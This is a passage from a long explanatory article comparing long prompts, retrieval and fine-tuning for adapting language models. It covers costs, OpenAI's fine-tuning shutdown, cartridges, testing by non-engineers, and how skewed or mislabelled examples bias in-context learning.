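Retrieval is cheaper still, and in the tests on small models it was at least as accurate as long prompts of random examples. With Sol, the bank would pay about $720 a month more to send 9,800 cached examples than to send 50 retrieved ones, but it would avoid building and maintaining a search system, which could easily take an engineer more than a day or two a month. At ten times the volume, the long prompts would cost over $7,000 a month more, and the search system would probably be the cheaper option.

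The cost may matter little to a small organisation. A clinic that asks Sol 20 questions a day about a 50-page manual (20,000 tokens) would pay $24 a month for input without caching. With a prompt as long as the bank's, it would pay about $322 a month without caching, or $56 if it wrote a 12-hour cache each morning and asked all its questions before the cache expired.

Long prompts have also become cheaper relative to short ones. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 60% more per uncached input token than GPT-5.5 did in August, but 20% less per cached token. The price per million cached tokens fell from $1.00 for GPT-6 Astra in September to $0.40 for GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

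### What a fine-tuned model costs

In November OpenAI still listed prices for customers who were already fine-tuning GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Training cost $25 per million tokens, so three passes through the bank's 274,000 tokens would cost about $21. Using the trained model cost $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens. If each question used 100 tokens for the instructions and message and 10 for the answer, 30,000 questions a month would cost less than $13.

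This is about a sixtieth of the cost of the cached long prompt on GPT-6.2 Sol. The comparison is between an old model and a new one, and it doesn't measure which sorts messages better. But it shows that long prompts cost more for a high-volume task with a fixed set of categories, at least in supplier charges.

Most of the cost of fine-tuning is staff time. Someone has to prepare the training file, choose the settings, compare versions of the model on held-back messages and deploy the best one. Much of this work has to be repeated when the task changes. If the bank adds a 78th category, it can add new examples to the end of its prompt and use them for the next question. With a fine-tuned model, it would first have to train and test a new version. A prompt also needs testing after such a change, but if it fails, the bank can edit it without another round of training.

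Hosting can also be expensive if the bank trains an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. Suppose a suitable server rents for $2 an hour. Running it all month costs about $1,460, whether customers send 30,000 messages or none. The number of monthly questions at which this becomes cheaper than a long prompt is

*N* = *H* ÷ *c*

where *H* is the monthly hosting cost and *c* is the cost of the cached examples per question. For the prompt of 9,800 examples, *c* is about 2.7 cents on Sol, so the server breaks even at roughly 54,000 questions a month. On Astra it would do so at about 13,600, and on Luna at over 500,000. The bank in this example has 30,000, so it should keep the long prompt if Sol or Luna is good enough, and consider its own server only if it would otherwise need Astra.

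Some suppliers host fine-tuned models and charge only for the tokens that customers use, which removes the fixed cost. OpenAI's service did this, which made fine-tuning practical for organisations that sent few queries.

### The end of OpenAI's fine-tuning service

OpenAI opened self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023. Customers could upload examples and start a training job without talking to anyone at the company, and thousands of organisations went on to train hundreds of thousands of models. OpenAI is now closing the service in stages, which OpenAI sets out on its list of planned shutdowns:

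- On May 7, 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the chance to start.
- On July 2, 2026, organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days could no longer train new ones.
- On January 6, 2027, the remaining customers will lose the ability to start new training jobs.

Existing fine-tuned models will work only until OpenAI retires their base models. It will retire GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, the only two models on the November list of fine-tuning prices, on January 14, 2027. The last day to train a new version is eight days earlier.

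OpenAI announced the January retirements on October 14, only three months ahead, although its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer with fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini models had asked whether their money would be wasted, and another had predicted six months' warning.

*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI explained the shutdown to developers. The company wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats, that prompting is "now cheaper and faster", and that it was seeing fewer uses that require fine-tuning.

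Whether prompting is cheaper depends on how long the prompt has to be. Many customers probably fine-tuned older models to make them answer in a fixed format or a particular tone. If a newer model does this after two sentences of instructions, prompting saves the cost of training and adds almost nothing to the cost of each question. The bank's categories, however, depend on thousands of past decisions by staff. If the bank needs all of them in the prompt, a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 would be much cheaper to run.

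OpenAI's statement is also weak evidence that customers no longer need fine-tuning. The company had not opened its newest models to fine-tuning. It lists fine-tuning as unsupported for GPT-6 Astra, so a customer who wanted the best available model already had to rely on prompts. Falling use of fine-tuning could reflect that limit as well as better prompting. Some forum users suspected that OpenAI wanted to save money or was short of computing power, but they offered no evidence.

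At least one customer disagrees that prompts are enough. In the thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, a user who creates fictional characters with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 wrote that a prompt with retrieval did not produce a consistent personality. This is a single report without test results, but keeping a personality consistent across a long conversation is harder than choosing a category, and the studies of sorting tasks don't cover it.

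Organisations that rely on prompts also have to deal with model retirements. GPT-5, released in August 2025, will shut down on December 11, 2026. OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommended GPT-5.4 nano as a replacement for fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 nano, which were due to shut down in October, but GPT-5.4 nano is itself due to shut down on April 1, 2027.

However, a customer that relies on a prompt loses less when a model is retired. The bank can send the same examples to the next model, or to another company's, and measure the accuracy on its held-back messages. It may have to adjust the wording, and the new model may make different mistakes. A customer with a fine-tuned model keeps the training data but loses the trained weights, and has to pay for training again if it can find a supplier that offers it. Organisations that fine-tune open-weight models avoid this problem because they hold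 the weights.

### Where fine-tuning is still available

When OpenAI announced its withdrawal, Google's Vertex AI was still selling fine-tuning for Gemini models and Amazon Bedrock for Anthropic's Claude models, according to Sawers. A customer would need to check which versions each service accepts, since a supplier may not offer fine-tuning for its latest model.

Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini for customers who started by March 31, 2026. It reported that hundreds of customers had processed trillions of tokens with fine-tuned versions of these models. Microsoft plans to keep fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o running until March 31, 2027, eleven weeks after OpenAI shuts the model down on its platform. This extra time for existing customers doesn't help an organisation that is choosing a method now.

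Open-weight models are the most dependable option for anyone who expects to rely on fine-tuning for years, because anyone can still train them with LoRA, whatever the large suppliers decide. The organisation then has to run the model itself or pay a hosting company to do so, and it takes on fixed costs that OpenAI's customers never paid directly.

A few companies are training more than before. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, described ordinary developers much as OpenAI did but saw the opposite trend at the top of the market. Sawers quotes Voss as saying that companies such as Cursor and Cognition, which make AI coding tools, now train models continuously on results from their own products. They have dedicated machine-learning teams and large clusters of chips. Voss says other companies have moved their effort into the prompts, tools and tests around a model.

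Another of Sawers's sources, the consultant Rinat Abdullin, says that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with the alternatives. Abdullin makes the same criticism of the most common kind of retrieval. Voss and Abdullin work in businesses that benefit when companies invest in the systems around a model, and Tessl, which published the article, benefits too. Their comments are much better evidence of what customers are buying than of which method gives better answers.

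The split makes economic sense. Cursor and Cognition handle so many similar requests that a small improvement in quality or cost per request can pay for a permanent training team. They also steadily collect more new data than any prompt could hold. A bank with 30,000 questions a month has neither the volume nor the staff to do the same.

### Compressing a long prompt

An organisation with too many questions for a long prompt can also train a compact substitute for the prompt. The basic technique, context distillation, uses one model in two roles. As the teacher, the model answers with the long prompt in its context window. As the student, it answers without the prompt, and training adjusts the student until its answers match. If *C* is the long prompt and *x* is a question, the training minimises the difference between two sets of probabilities for the next token:

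*p*(next token | *C*, *x*) and *p*<sub>student</sub>(next token | *x*)

Here the student learns from the probabilities the teacher assigned to all the categories for each message, which carry more information than the single correct category used in ordinary fine-tuning. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used this method to build the effect of a prompt of sample conversations into a model's weights, which freed the space the prompt had taken up in the context window.

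The student's adjustments can also go into a small cache, leaving the weights alone. Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) call such a cache a cartridge in *Cartridges*. An ordinary cache contains the keys and values that the model computed from the text, so its size grows with the length of the text. A cartridge contains a much smaller number of keys and values, and training sets them directly:

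1. The model reads parts of the documents and writes many questions and answers about them.
2. The teacher processes these conversations with the relevant text in its context window.
3. The student processes them with only the cartridge, and training adjusts the cartridge until the student's predictions match the teacher's.
4. For each real question, the supplier loads the finished cartridge in place of the documents.

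The written conversations were essential. When the researchers trained a cartridge only to predict the documents' text, it performed far worse than putting the documents in the prompt. This fits what Lampinen and colleagues found when they added a model's own inferences to its fine-tuning data.

Cartridges trained on the conversations matched the quality of the full prompt on difficult long-document tests, used 38.6 times less memory and let the same hardware process 26.4 times as much. At that ratio, the 12 gigabytes of stored keys and values for Llama 3.1 8B would shrink to about 0.3 gigabytes. Cartridges also let a model use documents longer than its context window. On the Kalamang translation test, a model with a 128,000-token window could draw on 484,000 tokens of material.

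These savings would matter most to an organisation that answers a very large number of questions about the same documents, because the computing time needed to train a cartridge is spread across all the questions that use it. The tests mostly involved long documents, so the bank would have to check whether a cartridge preserves the detail in thousands of short labelled examples.

Cartridges also bring back much of the upkeep of fine-tuning. The bank would have to train a new cartridge each time it changed its categories or switched models. Training requires access to the model's internal keys and values, which OpenAI's API does not provide, so the bank would need an open-weight model and somewhere to run it.

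## What changes for people who are not engineers

Training a cartridge or a set of LoRA weights takes an engineer, and many small organisations don't employ one. Chat products such as ChatGPT and Claude now let anyone upload a folder of files and describe a task in ordinary language, so the people who own the data can usually build the tool themselves, as the fifth premise requires. They have more trouble finding out how well it works, partly because they often can't tell which parts of their files the model has read.

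### The steps and who can do them

Suppose a clinic charges patients a fee for missed appointments, and its manager decides whether to waive it when a patient asks. The written policy covers illness and bereavement, but not a cancelled bus or a reminder sent to an old phone number. A spreadsheet holds 600 past decisions, each with the patient's explanation, the outcome and a one-line reason. The manager wants a model that has learned from these cases to draft decisions for reception staff.

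| Stage | With fine-tuning | Technical skill? | With a long prompt | Technical skill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparing the data | Collect the decisions and convert them to a training format | Yes | Choose documents and upload them | Little |
| Adapting the model | Choose settings and run the training | Some | Write instructions | No |
| Testing | Run held-back cases through each version and compare the results | Yes | Ask about held-back cases and compare the answers | Only for large tests |
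| Putting it into use | Connect the model to an application, and sometimes run a server | Yes | Share the project with colleagues | No |
| Changing it | Train and test a new version | Yes | Edit the files or instructions and test again | Only for large tests |

As OpenAI's self-serve service showed, the training itself doesn't always need an expert, but the formatting before it and the software around the finished model usually do. With a long prompt, the manager could do everything alone:

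1. Pick 100 decisions at random and set them aside for testing.
2. Remove patients' names from the other 500, shuffle them and save them as a text document.
3. Create a project in ChatGPT or Claude and upload the document along with the fee policy.
4. Write standing instructions, such as "Suggest whether to waive the fee, and quote the most similar past decision."
5. Paste in the patients' explanations from 50 of the test cases, each in a new chat, and compare the drafts with the real decisions.
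6. Revise the instructions, then test once more on the 50 cases not yet used, since the revisions may only have fixed the first 50.

The chats in a ChatGPT project can draw on one another. If the manager tells the model in one chat that its draft was wrong, the correction could influence later answers and make the test results look too good. Noting mistakes in a separate document is safer. Anthropic says chats in the same Claude project don't share context unless someone adds it to the project's files.

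Professionals in several fields have built tools this way. The participants in *Chaplains' Reflections on the Design and Usage of AI for Conversational Care* (2026) made chatbots by describing what they wanted to OpenAI's GPT Builder, and tested them by asking questions that called for a caring reply. In *Evaluation of a large language model (ChatGPT) versus human researchers*, health researchers used the same kind of tool, without writing code, to rate the risk of bias in published studies. They had already rated a set of studies themselves, so they could compare the model's ratings with their own. The clinic manager can make the same comparison using the 100 held-back decisions.

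### What happens to an uploaded file

A ChatGPT project keeps files, chats and standing instructions together. OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* lists a limit of 5 files per project for free users, 25 for Go and Plus subscribers, and 40 for Pro and business customers. Anthropic's *What are projects?* describes a similar arrangement for Claude, where free users can have up to five projects.

In both products, the model may receive only part of what the user uploads. OpenAI's most detailed description of the process is *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise*, which covers its product for large organisations. As of June 2026, ChatGPT Enterprise placed up to 110,000 tokens of text from uploaded documents directly in the prompt. It put the rest in a search index and retrieved passages when a question seemed to need them.

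At 150 tokens each, 500 of the manager's decisions come to 75,000 tokens and fit in full. A document with 1,200 decisions would come to 180,000 tokens, and ChatGPT Enterprise would include only about the first 730 before reaching its limit. If the document ran from oldest to newest, the model could reach the 470 or so most recent decisions only by searching. ChatGPT would still accept the upload, because it allows text files of up to 2 million tokens.

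Uploading the original spreadsheet could be a worse mistake. ChatGPT Enterprise normally processes spreadsheets with a Python program, even when they consist mostly of text. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT is given a spreadsheet with ten rows of text and tries to translate them with a Python library, which is less accurate than having the model translate them. Similarly, the program might count and filter the clinic's decisions without the model reading them as examples. OpenAI recommends exporting such files to a text-based format.

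ChatGPT may also fail to read scanned letters. OpenAI's *Uploading files and audio to ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT may not automatically include images embedded in project files, although it can read images in a PDF attached directly to a chat. A clinic with scanned records should test the model on a few of them before relying on it for the rest.

On paid plans, when a project's files approach the limit of the context window, Claude automatically switches to retrieving passages from them, which lets the project hold up to ten times as much. Anthropic says that answer quality stays the same and that working with such a project is similar to working with a regular one. A user who adds one more file could therefore go from a long prompt to retrieval without noticing.

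Users have complained about this uncertainty for years. Willison (2024) was frustrated that OpenAI didn't document how custom GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT) used uploaded files. Willison preferred Claude's projects because, at the time, they put everything in the prompt. Claude now also uses retrieval, so its users face a milder version of the same problem. In the OpenAI forum thread *Knowledge file upload limitations*, a user who wanted the model to process every document in full asked for guidance on the limits. Another user pointed to the Enterprise guide, the only guidance they had found.

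The switch may not harm the fee decisions, since retrieval is good at finding similar cases. It is riskier for a policy manual, where a search may miss an exception to a rule. OpenAI says its combination of prompt and search works well for specific questions but can struggle to summarise very large documents or compare several. It advises users to upload fewer, more focused documents and ask one question at a time. It also supplies sample instructions that make ChatGPT quote the exact text behind each answer. A manager can check the quotation in seconds, but it won't reveal an exception that the search missed.

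### How people without technical training write prompts

In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues asked ten people to build a GPT-3 chatbot using only ordinary language. Four were professional programmers, three were amateurs and three had little or no programming experience, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* interview with Qian Yang, one of the researchers. The participants tried out ideas as they occurred to them but struggled to make systematic progress. Many also treated the model like a person. They were reluctant to repeat an instruction because it felt impolite, even after the researchers told them it helped.

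Repeating instructions may matter less with current models than it did with GPT-3. Two other habits are more relevant to long prompts. Bashardoust, Feng and colleagues note in *The Effect of Education in Prompt Engineering*, reviewing earlier work, that novices in the 2023 study drew general conclusions from single results and relied on instructions more than examples. A folder of past decisions partly solves the second problem, because the manager can upload hundreds of examples instead of inventing them. But the manager may still draw general conclusions from single results, for example by changing the instructions after one bad draft, seeing the next draft improve, and concluding that the change worked.

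Newer studies have found similar difficulties with better models, although most had few participants. *Human-Centered Evaluation of an LLM-Based Process Modeling Copilot* (2026) reports on five experts from one organisation who tried a chatbot that draws diagrams of business processes. They understood what the tool was for but not how to use it effectively, which the study calls the "prompting paradox". They also wanted the chatbot to ask them questions when a request was unclear. The manager could ask for this in the project's instructions.

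*Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) studied first-time users of AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Many didn't know how much detail to give. Some described only the first step, and the agent treated it as the whole task. Others wrote very long prompts to keep the agent from going astray.

Training helps less than one might expect. Bashardoust and colleagues gave 29 science journalists a two-hour course that included how to use examples in a prompt and how to refine a prompt in stages. Before and after the course, each journalist used ChatGPT-3.5 to turn the summary of a medical study into a post of up to 280 characters. Half started with a study of psychiatric hospital care and half with one on gun violence, so that any difference in difficulty wouldn't distort the comparison.

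After the course, the journalists rated their own expertise higher but found ChatGPT less helpful. The change in experts' ratings of the posts depended on the difficulty of the task, and the effect on ordinary readers was mixed. All the journalists took the course, so the study can't separate its effect from that of practice. The study also used ChatGPT-3.5, which is long out of date. Still, the results are a reason not to use people's confidence in their prompts as a measure of quality. The journalists may have found ChatGPT less helpful because trained users notice more of its faults, which would be a useful result.

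### Whether testing is now the hard part

Long prompts have removed most of the technical work of adapting a model, which leaves testing as the largest job for someone like a clinic manager. Fine-tuned models needed testing too.

The manager can judge individual answers better than an engineer can, because the manager knows how the clinic has decided similar cases. One of the eight ChatGPT users in *From Prompting to Partnering* (2025) could not tell whether answers were accurate in a field they didn't know, and an engineer testing the clinic's tool would have the same problem.

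Measuring how often a model is wrong takes many test cases, even for someone who can judge each answer well. Yang warns against trusting ChatGPT with medical advice just because it answered three questions plausibly. A model that is wrong in one case out of five has a 51% chance (0.8<sup>3</sup>) of getting three randomly chosen cases right, but only about a 1% chance (0.8<sup>20</sup>) of getting twenty right. Even the manager's final test leaves doubt, since a model that agrees with 45 of 50 past decisions could plausibly have a true agreement rate anywhere between 79% and 96%.

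Technical people also test informally. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers recruited through social media, only 6% of them non-technical. Of the respondents, 82% had "vibe-tested" a model, meaning they tried it on their own prompts and judged the results by experience. The survey therefore provides little evidence about clinic managers, but it suggests that technical training doesn't by itself make people test systematically.

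Trying a model on one's own tasks is still worthwhile. In the same study, the researchers rewrote coding problems to suit different kinds of user and had language models judge the answers from each user's point of view. When the judge took a beginner's point of view, GPT-5.1 beat GPT-4o in 9% of comparisons on the original problems and 94% on the rewritten ones. Rewriting the problems without tailoring them to the user made almost no difference. The users were simulated and the tasks were all programming, but the reversal is large enough to show that a general ranking can be a poor guide for a particular user. The cases the manager held back are a better guide, if there are enough of them.

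Collecting enough judgements takes time. *LLARS* (2026) presents a shared workspace where specialists and developers write prompts and rate the results. It describes an email counselling project that aimed to find the smallest model that was good enough at writing subject lines. Eleven models produced 253 subject lines, and five professionals and a language model rated all of them, for a total of 1,518 ratings. Even for this small task, the professionals made 1,265 judgements. In interviews, six specialists and three developers said that working in one place saved considerable time, although people who already use a tool are likely to think well of it.

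Larger companies divide the work. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes agents that help staff run and interpret product experiments. Specialists supply questions and correct answers, which become repeatable tests. Some of the tests run every day, so a drop in accuracy shows that a recent change has broken something. The specialists do not need to know how to program, but someone has to build the system that runs the tests. The agents spread the specialists' practical knowledge around the company faster than their judgement. The same could happen at the clinic, where reception staff might be able to look up any past decision but not recognise a case that should go to the manager.

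OpenAI used to offer a ready-made testing system called Evals, with a dashboard for running tests and viewing results. On June 3, 2026, it announced that it would close Evals and two other products on November 30. One of the other two, Agent Builder, was part of a set of tools that OpenAI had launched with *Introducing AgentKit* (2025), less than fourteen months before the closing date.

| Product closing | What it was for | What OpenAI recommends instead |
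|---|---|---|
| Reusable prompts | Storing a prompt with OpenAI for use in applications | Put the prompt in the application's own code |
| Evals | Testing prompts and models against set cases | Promptfoo, an open-source testing program |
| Agent Builder | Building agents | The Agents SDK for programmers, or Workspace Agents in ChatGPT |

Only Agent Builder has a replacement that works through ordinary language. Promptfoo users write their tests in a configuration file and run them by typing commands (OpenAI, 2026). The change makes testing harder for a specialist who could use the Evals dashboard but doesn't program. It doesn't directly affect the clinic manager, who works in ChatGPT and can record the results in a spreadsheet. At two minutes a case, each round of 50 tests takes an hour and forty minutes by hand.

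A coding agent could lower this barrier. OpenAI offers a Promptfoo add-on for Codex, its coding agent, so a manager could describe the tests in ordinary language and have Codex write the file. The manager would still have to check that the tests grade answers correctly. This is easy when the answer is "waive" or "don't waive", but much harder when a model has to judge the tone of a letter that another model wrote.

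Fifty random past decisions may include no rare cases, such as a request from the parent of a teenage patient. *Botender* (2025) presents a tool that generates test cases designed to expose problems in a prompt. The manager could similarly ask a chatbot for awkward requests and decide the right answers before seeing the model's.

### Reviewing, correcting and deleting the data

An engineer who prepares a training file has to look at the format of the records and usually reads some of them. A manager can upload a folder without opening any of the documents, so wider access can mean that nobody reviews the data. If the clinic has been stricter with some groups of patients than with others, the old decisions could carry that bias into the new drafts. Some organisations do build in a review. Teachers checked the case material and refined the prompts for the two teaching chatbots in *Curriculum-Aligned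 Conversational AI to Support Pathology Self-Directed Learning in Preclinical Medical Students*.

Review also has to continue after the tool goes into use. In a shared ChatGPT project, anyone with edit access can change the instructions and add or remove files. A receptionist could upload an outdated fee policy, and every new chat could draw on it. A fine-tuned model changes only when it is retrained, so it is obvious when to test it. The manager can get some of the same protection by giving most staff chat access only and repeating the test after each change.

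It is unclear whether suppliers screen training files more strictly than prompts. A supplier can check a whole training file before training starts, but prompts and project files can change from one question to the next. In either case, the clinic has to find unfair fee decisions in its records itself, because they look like any other decisions and a filter for dangerous content would be unlikely to flag them.

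A bad record is much easier to fix in a prompt once someone finds it. The manager can read the document, correct the decision and start a new chat. With a fine-tuned model, the manager can correct the training file, but the old record has already influenced the weights, where nobody can look it up or edit it. The reliable fix is to retrain from the original model without that record. The same applies if a patient asks the clinic to delete their information.

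Deletion from a chat product is simpler but not instant. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says that a project file a user deletes is scheduled for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless OpenAI has to keep it longer for security or legal reasons. A court order created such a legal obligation in OpenAI's dispute with the New York Times, which OpenAI discussed in a public response. Deleting the file also doesn't delete a copy saved to the user's file library, and its text can remain in any chat that used it, so the manager would have to find and delete all of these to remove a patient's details completely.

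Putting data in a long prompt doesn't always keep it out of a model's weights. OpenAI may train its models on projects in a personal account if the account's "Improve the model for everyone" setting is on. It may train on a shared project only if the owner and every contributor have the setting on. By default, OpenAI doesn't train on content from its business, education and healthcare workspaces. A manager who tries long prompts on a personal account should switch the setting off before uploading records.

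## How skewed examples shape outputs

When the clinic manager puts 500 old fee decisions in a prompt, their faults go in too. These might include typing mistakes, a month of unusually strict rulings, or a habit of doubting certain patients. A model that learns a task from these records can also learn their faults, even though the records are nothing like examples of plainly harmful conduct. The sixth premise, that a long prompt is no less safe than fine-tuning, has to hold for ordinary records like these.

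When the examples in a prompt are skewed, the model's outputs skew the same way. Scattered errors usually do modest damage, but consistent errors do much more. Most of the experiments behind these findings used fewer than 40 examples, so they are a weak guide to prompts with hundreds.

### Four kinds of skew

| Kind of skew | What it is | How it could arise at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced labels | One answer appears far more often than the others | The manager kept every refusal but few of the approvals |
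| Order | Later examples influence the answer more than earlier ones | The file runs by date and ends with a month when a strict deputy decided |
| Wrong labels | The recorded answer is a mistake | A receptionist typed "charge" where the manager had written "waive" |
| Social bias | The record is accurate, but the decision treated a group unfairly | The manager doubted stories of cancelled buses more when patients came from a poorer estate |

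An imbalance becomes a problem when the proportions in the file differ from those in real life. If the clinic really refuses nine requests in ten, a tool that usually refuses may be right. Social bias is the hardest of the four to find, because checking the file against the original paperwork would turn up no errors.

### Weighing evidence between rules

A set of examples usually fits more than one rule. The clinic's decisions might fit a fair rule, "waive the fee if the patient could not have come", or a skewed one that also demands more proof from patients on one estate. Xie and colleagues proposed in 2022 that in-context learning amounts to weighing such rules. As Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) summarise the theory in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, the model uses the examples to work out which underlying concept produced them.

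In this account, a model starts with some inclination towards each rule, which comes from its training, and every example shifts the balance. If each example is *r* times likelier under the skewed rule than under the fair one, then after *n* examples

odds of the skewed rule = starting odds × *r<sup>n</sup>*

Suppose the odds start at 99 to 1 against the skewed rule, and each example is 1.05 times as likely under that rule as under the alternative. After 8 examples, the odds in favor of the skewed rule have grown by a factor of 1.05<sup>8</sup>, or about 1.48, so it is still very unlikely. After 95 examples, the factor is about 103, and the skewed rule is about as likely as not.

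| Examples | Probability of the skewed rule |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 8 | 1.5% |
| 50 | 10% |
| 95 | 51% |
| 150 | 94% |
| 200 | 99.4% |

Even a factor of 1.05 per decision requires a sizeable bias. Suppose the fair rule would refuse 40% of requests from the estate, and the clinic actually refused 55.5%. Each refusal then counts for the skewed rule and each approval counts against it, and the odds shift by an average factor of about 1.05 per decision. Only decisions about patients from the estate count, so the 95 needed to bring the odds to even might be about a fifth of the manager's 500. If the clinic had refused only 42%, it would take about 5,500 such decisions.

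This calculation is only an illustration. The starting odds are invented, and the formula treats the examples as independent, although ten decisions about the same family provide much less evidence than ten unrelated ones. It also assumes that models weigh evidence according to probability theory, which some of the experiments contradict. But if the account is even roughly right, a prompt that looks harmless with eight examples could have different effects with 500 from the same file, so the manager should test the full prompt rather than a short version.

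### Unbalanced labels and order

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) is the standard demonstration of the first two skews. The researchers gave versions of GPT-3 a few film reviews marked positive or negative and asked the model to classify a new one. The model favoured the label that was more common in the prompt, and favoured the label at the end even more. With three positive examples followed by one negative, nearly 90% of its answers were negative. Reordering the same four examples could move accuracy from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%.

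The bias also affected answers to factual questions. With four examples in the prompt, GPT-3 repeated an answer from the examples 50.2% of the time, although doing so was correct only 24.7% of the time.

Zhao and colleagues corrected for this with a method called contextual calibration. They replaced the new review with "N/A", which has no content, so any preference the model showed had to come from the prompt or from its training. They then divided the model's probability for each label by its probability for that label on "N/A":

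adjusted score = *p*(label | examples, new text) ÷ *p*(label | examples, "N/A")

With one prompt, the model rated the input "N/A" 61.8% positive and 38.2% negative. Calibration corrects for this bias by dividing the model's scores for a real review by its scores for "N/A". A review rated 60% positive and 40% negative then gets 0.60 ÷ 0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40 ÷ 0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the verdict changes to negative. Calibration improved accuracy by up to 30 points. On a set of news articles, with four examples in the prompt, it raised the largest GPT-3's accuracy from 61.0% to 85.9%. It made no real difference where the model was already accurate, as with eight film reviews as examples.

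The method needs the model's probabilities, which a chat product doesn't show, so the clinic manager couldn't use it. It also misses the subtler influence of the examples' subject matter. Jang, Jang and colleagues (2024), in *Rectifying Demonstration Shortcut in In-Context Learning*, built four prompts for sorting news into world, sports, business and technology. All four had the same balanced labels in the same order, but the articles in each leaned towards a different subject. An unbiased model should have given each category an average probability of 25% on the balanced test articles. The small open model GPT-J gave business 34% when the examples leaned towards business, and technology 28% when they leaned towards technology, compared with 18–21% with the other prompts.

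Jang and colleagues estimated this influence from the examples themselves. They had the model classify each example with the help of the others, once as written and once with its words shuffled, and divided by the average result. This raised the scores of two Llama 2 models by an average of 23% over ordinary prompting. The procedure took 16 extra runs with their eight examples, but with 500 examples it would take 1,000, each using almost the entire prompt.

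Calibration also fails when the imbalance is extreme. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) tested six open models with up to 8 billion weights on questions such as whether "barks, fetches sticks" describes a dog or a cat. With balanced examples, the models scored between 51% and 86% on the dog questions. When all eight examples had the label "cat", no model scored above 12%, and calibration still left a gap of 40 points. The largest model, Qwen3-8B, got 42% right with seven "cat" labels and none with eight.

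A single correct "dog" example just before the question restored one model's accuracy from 0% to 100%, while the same example at the start of the prompt had no effect. This suggests that ending short prompts with varied, correctly labelled examples is an easy safeguard. It doesn't solve the problem of a long file that ends with a month of a strict deputy's decisions, because the manager would have to know which of those decisions were correct.

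According to Liu, the collapse happens because the model treats the labels it has seen as a complete list of permitted answers. When the eight examples used five nonsense words as labels, the model gave "dog" a probability below 0.2% and put 42 to 67% on the nonsense words. In a test with four animals, leaving one out of the labels made the model 1.6 to 9.4 times less likely to choose it than when the examples were balanced. A bank that creates a 78th category should therefore add examples of it immediately, since a line in the instructions may not be enough.

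These results also count against the evidence-weighing account. Liu reasons that random nonsense labels point to no concept, so a model that weighed evidence would ignore them and rely on its prior knowledge of dogs. This argument isn't decisive, because such a model could also infer that the answer must come from the list it was shown. The account has more difficulty explaining what happened inside one Llama model, where the middle layers contained the correct answer almost every time but later layers overrode it.

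Liu found the same collapse with 16 examples in one very small model but did not establish whether it also occurs in prompts with hundreds. Other findings suggest the problem may be smaller there. The models had not been trained to follow instructions, and in one that had, the gap shrank to 18 points when Liu used its normal chat format. Bertsch and colleagues found that random reordering matters less in longer prompts, although grouping examples by category remained very damaging.

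Balancing and shuffling are still sensible precautions, though each has a drawback. Shuffling breaks up runs of the same answer, but some example always comes last, so the manager should try two or three orders on the held-back cases. Balancing the labels means leaving out real cases, and the examples no longer show how common each answer is.

An organisation can try to replace that information by stating the true proportions in the prompt. Bodner (2026) tried this in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* with Jev, a model from the company TypeSafe that takes a text and a list of options and returns a probability for each option. Stating the true proportions helped a little in one test and not at all in another. When the prompt gave the previous year's proportions for 2026 consumer complaints, Jev was 11.5 points less accurate than with the true ones, although the size of that loss is uncertain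 because there were only eight categories. Proportions estimated from 100 recent labelled complaints worked about as well as the true ones.

### Wrong labels

Early research suggested that wrong labels in a prompt's examples hardly matter. Min and colleagues tested 12 models, the largest of them GPT-3, on 26 datasets, normally with 16 examples. When they replaced the correct labels with random ones, scores fell by only 0 to 5 points. The examples still helped because they showed the model which labels existed, what the inputs looked like and how to lay out an answer. Replacing the inputs with unrelated text usually lowered scores by 3 to 16 points.

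Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, swapped the labels "positive" and "negative" in a growing share of the examples, up to all of them, and scored the answers against the true labels. When every label is swapped on a two-way task, a model that ignores the examples keeps its usual score, while one that follows them perfectly scores close to zero. With 16 examples per label, small models' scores barely changed, but the score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, one of the largest models, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%.

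The two results are consistent if models use examples as evidence for a rule. Random labels contradict one another, so they support no particular rule and the model falls back on its training, whereas swapped labels all support the same wrong rule. For an organisation, the number of errors in a file therefore matters less than whether the errors follow a consistent pattern.

Larger models were more easily misled by swapped labels, and *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) found the same pattern in newer models, with and without instruction training. But instruction training can also make a model keep using a label's ordinary meaning. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, the accuracy of Google's PaLM fell to 31% when every label was swapped, while the instruction-trained version never fell clearly below chance.

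Small models may follow inverted labels without learning the rule behind them. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models shown film reviews with inverted labels gave the inverted answer about half the time, which is what guessing would produce. It also reports that no answer matched both the true and inverted labels, but none could have, because the two always differ.

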